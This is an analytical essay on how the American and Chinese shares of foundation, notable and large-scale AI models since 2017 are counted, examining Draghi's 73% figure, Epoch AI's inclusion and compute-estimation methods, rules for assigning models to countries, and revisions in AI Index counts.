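# The share of frontier AI models developed in the United States and China since 2017

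## The claim that 73% of foundation models are American

A widely quoted figure for the American share of AI models appears in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission. In the chapter on computing and AI in Part B, Draghi wrote that "73% of foundational models developed since 2017 are from the US" and that 15% are from China. He then warned that Europe risks becoming "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad", at first for general-purpose AI and later for specialised uses in cars, banking, telecoms, health care and retail.

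According to the European Commission's page on *The future of European competitiveness*, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi for the report in September 2023, and its analysis went into the "competitiveness compass", the economic roadmap that the Commission presented in January 2025. Few of the report's readers are likely to have noticed that the 73% comes from a count of only 125 models that stops around January 2023. The number is probably about right for what it counts, but it supports less of the report's warning than its place in the text suggests.

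### Foundation models, weights and the year 2017

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Before such models existed, developers usually trained a separate neural network for each task, such as speech recognition or translation, often on examples that people had labelled by hand. With a foundation model, developers do a long general training first, then adapt the model with a little extra training or just give it instructions. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, writes essays, answers questions and translates passably, though it was not built specifically for translation.

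Foundation models existed before they had that name. Researchers at Stanford University proposed it in August 2021, according to LEAM's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023), a German feasibility study. The existing term, "large language model", fitted badly because developers also train foundation models on images, video or DNA sequences, and because some large language models only translate. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Draghi's 73% is a share of foundation models, most of which were never at the frontier.

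Counts usually start in 2017 because Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents the meaning of each token by a list of numbers called a vector. Ambiguous words make this difficult. The German word *Bank* can mean a bench or a financial institution. In the sentence "Die Bank verleiht Geld" (the bank lends money), the transformer computes how closely the vector for *Bank* matches the vector of every other token, and gets a high value for *Geld*, money. It then adds up all the vectors, each weighted by its match, to produce a new vector for *Bank* that is closer to the financial meaning. Repeating this operation, called self-attention, over many layers lets a model draw on long stretches of text, whereas earlier language models could handle only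 a few words at a time.

The design also suits training without human labels. The developer hides a word in a text, or cuts the text off, and the training procedure adjusts the model until it predicts the missing word well. Any amount of ordinary internet text can therefore serve as training material. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, are the earliest foundation models that LEAM names. So 2017 is a sensible start date, and moving it back a few years would probably change little. But starting then puts small research models from 2018 in the same total as the far larger commercial ones that came later.

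Researchers usually express that difference in size as training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a measure of speed, the number of such operations per second. A model is made up of numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model. They start as random values, and training adjusts them gradually to improve the model's predictions. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

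Who has the file greatly affects dependence. Some developers let others download the weights and run them under a licence, which makes the model open-weight. For example, the German IT company T-Systems runs the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on servers in Germany and processes the data there, according to its documentation, *Available Models*. Other developers keep the weights to themselves and offer a hosted model, which users can reach only through servers chosen by its owner, usually through an API (a programming interface). The top American models are mostly hosted, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had become the most widely used open-weight family by 2025, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*.

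The large German companies that LEAM interviewed did not want to build foundation models. They wanted to adapt existing ones with their own data, but their compliance rules often forbade it, because the models were available only through APIs and the data would have had to leave the European Economic Area. A count of models by country does not reflect these restrictions, since an American model adds one to the American total whether anyone can download it or it is available only through an API.

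### Where the 73% comes from

Draghi's endnote to the sentence cites the LEAM study. The initials stand for Large European AI Models, an initiative that the German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband, started in 2021. The federal economics ministry commissioned the study, and the association led the work and published the result in January 2023. Its purpose was to establish how Germany could build and run a supercomputing centre for training large models. The comparison between countries takes up one chapter, and a footnote sets out the method. The researchers took a dataset that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues had published in 2022, filtered it for foundation models, added recent releases, and arrived at 125 models from the transformer onwards. (Sevilla's group went on to become Epoch AI, a research institute whose database many later counts use.)

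If the percentages are shares of those 125 models, the only whole numbers that fit are 91 American models and 19 Chinese ones, which leaves 15 for the rest of the world. Each model is worth 0.8 of a percentage point, so changing the inclusion or country of six models can move a share by about five points. The footnote has no criteria for what counts as a foundation model and no rule for classifying models with makers in several countries. BLOOM, for example, is hard to classify because a collective from more than 250 institutions trained it on a supercomputer in France.

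Decisions about which models to include and where to assign them may have affected the count. The research organisation Fraunhofer (2023), one of whose institutes worked on the study, gave Europe's share as less than 2%, or at most two of the 125 models. Yet the chapter discusses three European models by name: BLOOM, Luminous from the German company Aleph Alpha, and the Swedish GPT-SW3. If Fraunhofer's figure comes from the same count, the compilers must have left out at least one of the three or assigned it elsewhere. One more model would hardly change the American share, but it would raise Europe's from 1.6% to 2.4%, so neither figure is likely to be a reliable measure of how far behind Europe is.

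The date is a more serious weakness. The count ended about twenty months before the report came out in September 2024, although "developed since 2017" reads as if it ran to 2024. At that point OpenAI had not released GPT-4, and Mistral, the French company that Draghi names in the same paragraph as one of Europe's few model builders, did not exist. Draghi adds in an endnote that around two thirds of the notable machine-learning models of 2023 came from the United States, according to the AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on AI. That is a little lower than 73%, but it covers a single year and a different category of model, so it neither updates nor contradicts the older number.

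The figure comes from an industry association that wants a national computing centre and so has an interest in showing a wide gap. This seems a weak reason to doubt it, since most of the data came from outside researchers and the AI Index also finds a large American majority. If anything, the 73% and 15% shares understate the American and Chinese lead, because they count a near-copy of an existing model the same as GPT-3. LEAM divided models roughly into breakthroughs, extensions of existing types, and near-copies. All the breakthroughs and most of the extensions came from the United States and China, and models from EU countries tended to use less training compute.

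The same count attributes 86% of the models to industry and 13% to academic research, so "American" in Draghi's sentence mostly means that a company in the United States made the model. LEAM traces the important American advances to a few laboratories, chiefly those of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The state has a larger role in China, where public money paid for much of Wu Dao 2, the Beijing Academy of AI model that the study treats as the country's first big breakthrough.

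### How the numbers changed in retelling

KI Bundesverband (2023) was already rounding the American share up to about 75% in its press release of 24 January 2023. Part A of Draghi's report, which contains the main analysis, rounds it down to "around 70%" in a passage that Fraunhofer ISST quotes. That sentence leaves out China and goes on to American dominance of cloud computing. Kroet (2024) repeated this version in *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi* on the day the report was published. The figures of 70%, 73% and 75% all come from one finding, though a reader could take them for three, and the difference between the highest and lowest is about six models.

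Changes of meaning distorted the claim more than the rounding did. Fraunhofer wrote that 73% of major AI models "are currently being developed" in the United States, but the figure is a total built up over more than five years. The Decoder's *German initiative aims to build a European AI infrastructure* presented the same percentages as evidence of market power, under a heading about dominance of the AI market. The percentages measure models developed, not users or revenue, and some of the 125 models had many users while others had hardly any. heise online's *Draghi competition report* repeated the claim correctly, with both percentages and the starting year.

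For 2024, the AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from Europe, and Business Data Solutions' *Foundation Models* reproduces these figures. Notable models are those that Epoch AI's curators list for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being highly cited. The list can include models that are not foundation models, and it omits many foundation models.

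Draghi repeated these numbers in a speech in Brussels in September 2025. According to the summary in Particle News' *Draghi warns EU is falling further behind*, he said the United States had produced 40 "large foundation models" the year before, China 15 and the EU three. This version kept the correct year but mislabelled the models and attributed Europe's total to the EU, which is smaller than Europe. Four months later, *AI power play*, a Euronews article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, also omitted the year. It opened with the statement that the United States "has produced 40 AI foundation models", China 15 and all of Europe three.

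These figures cannot be right as totals. LEAM had already found 91 American foundation models by the start of 2023, more than twice the all-time total that the Euronews article gave three years later. The article presented one year's additions to a curated list as all the models ever developed. The error also makes Europe's position look permanent, because it implies that Europe has only ever developed three models, when three is the count for a single year.

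The two sets of figures are also easy to confuse because 15 appears in both. In Draghi's 2024 report, it is China's percentage. In the AI Index, it is the number of Chinese models, which make up 26% of the 58 that the three regions released. China's share may have risen from 15% to 26% in two years, but the comparison cannot separate growth in China from a change in what the compilers counted. Draghi's figure covers foundation models worldwide over more than five years, while the AI Index figure covers notable models in a single year and leaves out every country outside the three regions.

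What do such counts include, and how do their compilers decide whether a model is American or Chinese? Under fixed rules, what have the two countries' shares been since 2017, and have they changed? And what do the shares mean for a government's control over the AI that its hospitals, banks and ministries rely on? Draghi went straight from the percentage to the danger of total dependence. But a German company that runs GLM 5.2 on servers in Germany depends on a foreign developer in a different way from one that sends its data to an American API, though both would be counted as using a foreign model.

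## How models are selected, counted and assigned to countries

National counts drawn from the same Epoch AI database can differ on which country is ahead. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a paper on the economics of the AI supply chain, counts 68 American models and 79 Chinese ones for the same year. Akimitsu calls them frontier models, but the sample has 164 models from 2025 alone, so it must include some far below the frontier.

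Neither count looks like a mistake. To calculate a national share from the database, a compiler chooses which models to include, assigns each to a country, and copies the data on a particular day. Any of these choices can change a share by several percentage points, and the choice of models can apparently reverse the ranking.

### Choosing the models

According to Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents the database's fields, there are 3,731 entries, of which 1,128 meet the conditions for a notable model. Getting into the database at all is easy: there must be reliable documentation of the model, it must learn from data, and someone must actually have trained it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out what makes a model notable, and any one of these is enough:

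- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
- historical significance
- a judgement by Epoch's staff that the model is just as notable for some other reason

GraphCast only forecasts the weather, but it meets these conditions because it was the best model for that task when it came out. The conditions exclude competent models that set no records, cost little and have few citations. When a developer releases one model in several sizes, the database usually includes only the version that took the most compute.

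The conditions probably favour rich developers. A company's model qualifies automatically if the company spends enough on training, regardless of the model's quality, while a model from a university in a smaller country has to qualify through records or citations. The benchmark rules may add to the problem, because the best model for a language with few researchers may have no recognised benchmark to lead. A recognised benchmark needs 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a reputable peer-reviewed publication.

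Chinese models also seem to be underrepresented. To study the growth of Chinese training compute, Epoch AI used all models in the database because Chinese ones "have been less likely to be notable historically". Its staff also find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) likewise warns that the curators may overlook releases from countries with less coverage. This could partly explain why China trails among the notable models of 2025 but leads in Akimitsu's wider sample.

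The only condition for counting a model as large-scale is training compute above 10^23 FLOP, so no judgement of merit is needed. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes this as roughly the scale of GPT-3 and above. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator, does not qualify because its reported training compute is below the threshold.

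The drawback of a fixed compute threshold is that it falls further behind the frontier each year. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), so a threshold that only a few leading laboratories could cross in 2020 is within reach of many ordinary developers five years later. Training Grok-3, from the American company xAI, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 4,600 times the minimum for a large-scale model. It still counts as one model in its country's total, the same as a model just above the minimum. Epoch AI has warned that regulators face the same problem and will have to deal with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising their thresholds.

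The EU uses two training-compute thresholds in applying its AI Act. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, and their providers have extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

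By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. By developer, 20 came from American companies, six from Google DeepMind, four from Chinese companies, two from Mistral in France and one from Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Several of the non-American models are only just above the threshold. Raising it by a quarter, to 1.25 × 10^25, would cut the Chinese total from four to two and the American total from 20 to 18. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they exceed it. These include two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, so the Chinese total could also be too low.

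Epoch searched for models from some companies more thoroughly than others. Its staff reviewed every recent release from seven developers with enough hardware to train models at this scale (six American companies and China's ByteDance). They looked for other developers' models mainly through benchmark results, leaderboards (two of them Chinese) and download counts, so they could have missed a large Chinese model with poor or unpublished test results.

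Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out, so unlike a fixed threshold, this one rises as models grow. But another version of the same page and the description of the database field give the top five instead. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records only that staff clarified the criterion in May 2025. The choice matters because so few models qualify. If ten qualify in a given year, each adds ten percentage points to its country's share for that year.

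### Estimating training compute

Developers often do not publish their training compute, and only 1,429 of the 3,731 entries have a figure for it. Epoch uses the developer's figure if one has been reported. The other figures are estimates by Epoch's staff, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how they are made.

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time and the peak speed of each chip, then reduce the result because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak speed. OpenAI's ImageGPT, for instance, took about 2,500 days of work on a V100, an Nvidia chip that can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. If it achieved 30% of that speed, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

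Epoch prefers to count the operations directly when it has enough information, because this requires no guess about how busy the chips were. For a language model built on the transformer, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 comes from the way training works. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training procedure then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as many operations again, another four.

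DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, shows why N has to be the number of parameters in use. It has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which means that it consists partly of many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. In total it has 671 billion parameters, but it uses about 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

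DeepSeek-V3's training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is 33 times the threshold for a large-scale model and a third of the EU's higher threshold of 10^25. Calculating it from all 671 billion parameters, instead of only those active for each token, would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too much, and would wrongly place the model above the EU's higher threshold.

When a developer publishes enough information to use both methods, the results can agree closely. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from 6ND, a difference of about 9%. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach, so companies checking whether they exceed a legal threshold do much the same calculation.

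If the developer has published neither the hardware nor the size of the model and its training data, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to models whose compute is known, showing how scores rise with compute, and reads off how much compute the model's score would normally require. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, hiding the true figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate alone would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's compute threshold.

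Some estimates depend on weaker evidence. For Mistral Large, Epoch combined the known training cost with the prices a cloud company charged for chips. The American company Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed an earlier Inflection model with that much compute. This seems a reasonable guess, but it is also why the model is on the list of 33.

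Epoch labels each entry by how far off its least certain figure might be. "Confident" means within a factor of three either way, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. A threefold error hardly matters for a model with a thousand times the required compute, but it can determine whether a model near a threshold is counted. For DeepSeek-V3, a factor of three gives a range of 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the top of which is just below the EU's higher threshold.

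### When leading laboratories publish less

The estimates have become worse for the most important American models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The two better methods need these figures. Of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI rates none of its estimates for these 19 as high-precision. It gives that rating to its estimates for three of the four Chinese models on the list.

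Eight of the 19 models have no numerical estimate. All eight come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and they include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three are "reasoning" models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering, so their benchmark scores are a weaker guide to how much computation went into training them. Epoch included them anyway because their developers had the hardware and had probably built them on models that were already above the threshold.

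Keeping only the entries with a numerical estimate of training compute would remove these eight models. China's share of the list would then rise from 12% (four of 33) to 16% (four of 25), and the American share, with Google DeepMind included, would fall from 79% to 72%. Poleg, a writer on technology and the economy, filters the data this way to chart each country's share of training compute. The filter may affect such a chart more than a count of models, because the missing models are likely to be among the biggest.

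When a developer doesn't disclose how much compute a model used, estimating it from benchmark scores can give too high a figure. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so a recent model may have used much less than its scores suggest. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores. If American models with undisclosed compute are unusually efficient, these estimates will exaggerate how much compute American companies use.

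Secrecy can therefore bias different shares in different directions. In a count of models above a compute threshold, the main risk is omitting American models. This effect is probably small at 10^23 FLOP, because any flagship model from these laboratories is far above that threshold. It matters more at 10^25, especially for the smaller versions that companies sell alongside their flagships. Comparisons of total compute could err in either direction. When Epoch AI added score-based estimates for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to its study of Chinese compute growth, the results did not change noticeably. But the data were from January 2025, and disclosure has worsened since then. Stanford HAI said in 2026 that American models still appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but that nobody can fully substantiate the comparison for recent years.

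### Deciding a model's country

Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the model's paper works at an institution there. A model with authors in two countries therefore counts once for each. Our World in Data also lets a model count for several countries this way, but applies the rule to large-scale models.

Epoch AI treats those same large-scale models differently in its own chart, assigning each one to the country where its developer has its headquarters. Models developed jointly by organisations from different countries go into a separate "Multinational" category and don't count towards either country. For the study of Chinese compute growth, Epoch instead counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers has its headquarters in China.

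Another option is fractional counting, which divides each model among its countries. Poleg splits each model's training compute equally among them. The table applies three of these rules to five invented models. Its fractional column uses the countries of the authors' institutions.

| Invented model | By authors' institutions | By headquarters | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an American company, all authors in the US | US 1 | US 1 | US 1 |
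| B: a Chinese company, all authors in China | China 1 | China 1 | China 1 |
| C: an American company and a Chinese university | US 1, China 1 | Multinational 1 | US ½, China ½ |
| D: an American company, authors at its US and French laboratories | US 1, France 1 | US 1 | US ½, France ½ |
| E: a French company that fine-tuned an American model | France 1 | France 1 | France 1 |
| Total | US 3, China 2, France 2 | US 2, China 1, France 1, Multinational 1 | US 2, China 1½, France 1½ |

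Counting by authors' institutions gives seven credits for five models. The United States contributed to 60% of the models and China to 40%, but the percentages for the three countries add up to 140%. Dividing by the seven credits instead gives 43% for the United States and 29% for China. The shares are 40% and 20% by headquarters, and 40% and 30% with fractional counting. The United States has one and a half times as many models as China by authors' institutions, twice as many by headquarters, and a third more with fractional counting.

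Fractional counting is probably the best of these methods for calculating shares, since the parts always add up to 100% and joint work is still counted. But it arbitrarily gives a university that contributed one author as much credit as a company that contributed fifty and paid for the computers. For a model like BLOOM, built by a collective with more than 250 institutions, it would also credit small fractions to many countries, most of which could not have built the model themselves.

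A country's share also depends on the total its models are divided by. Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 covers seven countries and territories, which have 89 models in total. Another chart in the same chapter shows 95 notable models for that year, and a third covers only the United States, China and Europe, which have 82. The 50 American models are therefore 56%, 53% or 61% of the total, depending on the chart.

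The classification of Google DeepMind affects the national shares more than any other borderline case. It is based in London but has an American owner. If its six models above 10^25 FLOP count as American, the United States has 79% of the 33 models at that scale and the United Kingdom has none. If they count as British, the shares are 61% and 18%. Stanford HAI's tally of organisations includes DeepMind's research under Google, which has 12 notable models for 2025. The United Kingdom has only one for that year, so most of Google's are evidently not counted as British, even though the company's largest AI laboratory is in London. Epoch AI does not say where it puts Google DeepMind in its headquarters-based chart. The chart gives the United Kingdom 42 large-scale models, compared with 45 for the whole EU, which is hard to explain unless some of DeepMind's are included.

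The better treatment depends on what the share is used for. A count that leaves out London gives a misleading picture of where skilled researchers work. Assigning models by ownership is more useful for showing who can withdraw a model or change its terms, since Google's management in California ultimately makes those decisions.

The same problem arises with Meta, which has a research laboratory in Paris. Hugo Touvron, the first author listed on the Llama 2 paper, worked there, as did some of his co-authors. Epoch AI lists the model under Meta AI and the United States. This is correct if models are assigned by headquarters, but France gets no credit for the model. If models are assigned by authors' institutions, the country depends on whether the compiler treats Meta's Paris laboratory as a French institution or as a branch of an American one.

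Counting Hong Kong as part of China makes less difference. Stanford HAI lists it separately, with one notable model in 2025, so combining them would raise China's total from 30 to 31. The effect is larger over a longer period, since the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has ten notable models from 2014 to 2025. Even a single university can be hard to assign, because the 2025 tally includes that university's research institute in Shenzhen, on the mainland.

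National models built on a foreign base, like model E in the table, are a more serious problem for anyone interested in dependence. Each of the three rules credits E entirely to France. Building on an existing model is common, and 709 entries (19%) in Epoch's database have a base model on record. An entry's training compute also includes the compute used to train its base. If an institute in Greece trained DeepSeek-V3 further on Greek text using 10^22 FLOP, it would use 0.3% of the compute the original took, far too little for a large-scale model. The entry's total would still be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so Greece could appear to have developed a large-scale model of its own.

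Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP does not count fine-tuned versions separately, and its study of Chinese compute growth removed them. The description of the country chart for large-scale models mentions no such step, so that chart may include some fine-tuned versions.

Compilers could borrow a cut-off from EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with the legal duties that follow, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 110 times what the Greek institute used. The rule concerns legal responsibility and does not cover nationality, but a count that followed it would come closer to what most people mean when they say a country has developed a model.

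### Why figures for past years change

Epoch keeps adding models from earlier years, and sometimes an older model stops counting as notable. Stanford HAI copies the data once for each edition of the AI Index, so two editions can give quite different totals for the same year. The 2025 edition, based on a copy from 17 March 2025, lists 61 notable models for 2024, while the 2026 edition, based on a copy made eleven months later, lists 98. Between the two copies, the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37.

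The increase for 2024 is mostly due to delay. Epoch runs an automated search every week and aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but it may take months to record less prominent ones. Some models can qualify only later, because a paper needs years to collect 5,000 citations and a model's historical significance often becomes clear only after others have built on it. Stanford HAI found no notable models from universities alone in 2024 and warned against taking the zero literally, partly for this reason.

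The fall for 2018 is probably related to the citation rule. In early 2024 the threshold was 1,000 citations, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. It is now 5,000, which would exclude many older academic papers that once qualified. The changelog does not mention the increase, and the database's public FAQ still gives the old number, so it is unclear exactly when the threshold rose.

Because of these revisions, a trend shown in one edition may not be real. The 2025 edition showed notable models falling from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024, a drop of 42%, and suggested that larger training runs and increasingly complex technology might be responsible. The 2026 edition lists 119 and 98 models for the same years, a drop of 18%, so more than half of the apparent decline came from models that Epoch had not yet recorded. The 2026 edition also shows a small decline from 98 models in 2024 to 95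 in 2025, which could well become a rise in the next edition.

Comparing totals from different editions of the data can be misleading. If the 2024 total comes from the older edition and the 2025 total from the newer one, the number of notable models appears to grow by 56%, but the newer edition alone shows a 3% fall. The same problem affects national totals, so both years of any comparison should come from the same copy of the data.

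Delays in recording models can also distort shares, because they affect some countries more than others. Epoch records models from closely watched companies within days, and many of these companies are American. Models added months later are more likely to come from smaller developers or from countries with less English-language coverage. An older version of Epoch's page on large-scale models listed 14 from the EU and six from the United Kingdom, while the current version lists 45 and 42. Some of that growth comes from new releases, but some probably comes from late additions. The American share for the most recent year may therefore be too high at first, although well-known Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now get prompt attention too.

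Counts for the current year can be very incomplete. Akimitsu's sample has 23 models for 2026 up to July, but seven months at the 2025 rate would have produced more than 90. Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional. AI companies are unlikely to have cut their releases by three quarters, so Epoch had probably not yet recorded most of the missing models.

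## American and Chinese shares from 2017 to 2026

According to Epoch AI's database, American developers released more notable models than Chinese developers in 2025, but fewer large-scale ones. Both counts are probably right, because a model has to stand out in some way to be notable but only needs enough training compute to be large-scale.

China has gained on the United States by both measures since 2023. The pace is harder to determine because Epoch keeps adding models from past years. Press reports that China's output doubled in 2025, for example, seem to be mistaken.

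### Notable models

Stanford's AI Index has published these counts for the last three full years:

| Year of release | Date of the data | United States | China | American models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 edition | 61 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 17 March 2025 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 2025, first version | 12 February 2026 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 2025, revised | 22 April 2026 | 59 | 35 | 1.7 |

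Fudan University quotes the American and Chinese counts for 2023 in its summary of the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) has the original counts for 2024, and its *Research and Development* (2026) has those for 2025.

No other country comes close to the United States or China. *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025) lists France third with three models, and Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia with one each. In the first version of the 2025 counts, South Korea was third with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

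Many articles still use the figures of 50 and 30, but Stanford replaced them soon after publication with counts from a newer copy of Epoch's data. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) now lists 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models for 2025, and adds Singapore to the countries with one model.

Newly discovered models explain only part of the increase. The combined national counts rose by 18, but the worldwide number of notable models for 2025 rose by seven, from 95 to 102. Most of the difference probably comes from models already on the list that were assigned a first or second country. South Korea's count grew by 60% in ten weeks, while the American and Chinese counts each grew by about 17%, so a small country's total is especially unreliable soon after the end of a year.

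The revision also turned the small worldwide decline from 2024 to 2025 into a small rise, since the total for 2024 stayed at 98.

### Did China's output double in 2025?

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that China's model count "doubled from 15 the previous year" to 30, while the American count "grew more modestly". The 15 comes from the 2025 edition of the AI Index and the 30 from the 2026 edition. Between the two editions, Epoch raised the worldwide total for 2024 from 61 models to 98.

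Some of those 37 extra models must have been Chinese or American. Countries other than the United States and China had only six of the original 61 models for 2024 and about 15 of the 95 in the first count for 2025. If all 37 additions had been theirs, their total would have fallen from 43 in 2024 to about 15 in 2025, which isn't plausible.

Stanford HAI also wrote in the 2026 edition that releases fell from 2024 to 2025 in all major areas. If this is right, the updated count for 2024 must be above 30 for China and above 50 for the United States. China's 2024 count would then have at least doubled, from 15 to 31 or more, because Epoch's staff found models they had missed. Chinese releases would have fallen slightly from 2024 to 2025 instead of doubling.

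The statement about a general fall is somewhat doubtful. According to Bett, all major areas also released fewer models in 2024 than in 2023, so the 2026 edition may have kept a sentence from the previous one. Stanford HAI also left the statement in the revised report, where it is hard to reconcile with a worldwide total that rose by four. Chinese releases may therefore have grown slightly in 2025. But if the February data included at least 31 Chinese models for 2024, growth to 35 would be an increase of at most 13%.

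China's gain in share needs the same correction. In the first-published figures, China's share of the American and Chinese total rose from 27% in 2024 to 38% in 2025. But if the number of models fell everywhere in 2025, the 98 models for 2024 must include at least 51 from the United States, 31 from China, six from South Korea and three from Europe. Leaving aside models attributed to several countries, at most 58 could then be American, and China's share in 2024 was already about 35% or more. Most of China's gain therefore probably came before 2025, and the first counts for 2024 missed it.

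### Large-scale models

China is ahead of the United States in large-scale models. For 2025, Akimitsu counts 79 Chinese models (48% of the sample) and 68 American models (41%) in Epoch's data as of July 2026. The other 17 models came from elsewhere.

This sample is almost certainly Epoch's list of models above 10^23 FLOP, because the yearly counts nearly match. The sample has 30 models for 2022, 121 for 2023 and 168 for 2024, and the totals behind Epoch's chart of large-scale models are 30, 119 and 166. Late additions would explain the differences of two.

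Epoch AI's page on large-scale models covers earlier years, but its figures seem inconsistent. The summary attributes over half of the models to the United States and a quarter to China. In the page's chart data, the last running totals, from September 2025, are 169 for China, 320 for the United States, 383 for multinational models, 444 for other countries and 453 for the United Kingdom. Taken literally, these totals would mean that the United Kingdom had developed more large models than the United States.

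Each category's total appears to include the categories before it. Subtracting each total from the next gives 169 Chinese models, 151 American, 63 multinational, 61 from other countries and nine British. The close match with Akimitsu's yearly sample sizes supports this reading. Epoch smooths the totals slightly, so the yearly figures below could be off by one or two.

| Released | China | United States | Multinational | United Kingdom | Other | Total |
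|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2021 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 2022 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| 2023 | 45 | 38 | 12 | 1 | 23 | 119 |
| 2024 | 58 | 59 | 25 | 3 | 21 | 166 |
| 2025, to early September | 62 | 42 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 124 |
| All | 169 | 151 | 63 | 9 | 61 | 453 |

On these figures, 37% of large-scale models are Chinese and 33% are American, far from the summary's "over half" and "a quarter". The summary's wording is probably out of date. An earlier version of Epoch AI's page has the same sentence about the two leading countries, followed by much smaller numbers for the EU and the United Kingdom. Epoch's staff apparently updated the European numbers but not the proportions.

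The counts for Britain also differ, with 42 models in the summary and nine in the data. Nine seems too few to include all of Google DeepMind's large models. Epoch may have counted them as British in the summary but put many of them in the multinational category in the chart.

The multinational category is big enough to change who leads. If all 63 of its models had an American developer and were counted as American, the United States would have 214 models to China's 169. The United States would also lead 50 to 45 in 2023 and 84 to 58 in 2024, but China would still lead 62 to 53 in 2025. So I would not put much weight on China's apparent lead in 2023, but its lead in 2025 is fairly solid, and Akimitsu's count for the full year is consistent with it.

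### Why one database has two leaders

For 2025, the United States has more notable models than China, 59 to 35, but China has more large-scale models, 79 to 68. The order reverses because at least 44 of China's large-scale models, more than half, did not make the notable list. The comparison is rough because the lists come from different months and Stanford credits joint models to several countries, but these differences are too small to explain the gap.

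The main reason is probably that 10^23 FLOP is no longer a large amount of training compute, and many Chinese companies and institutes can afford it. Most of the resulting models are competent but don't set records, and training a model near the threshold costs too little for it to qualify as notable on cost alone. The leading American laboratories release fewer models near the threshold and more that cost many millions of dollars to train, which automatically qualify as notable.

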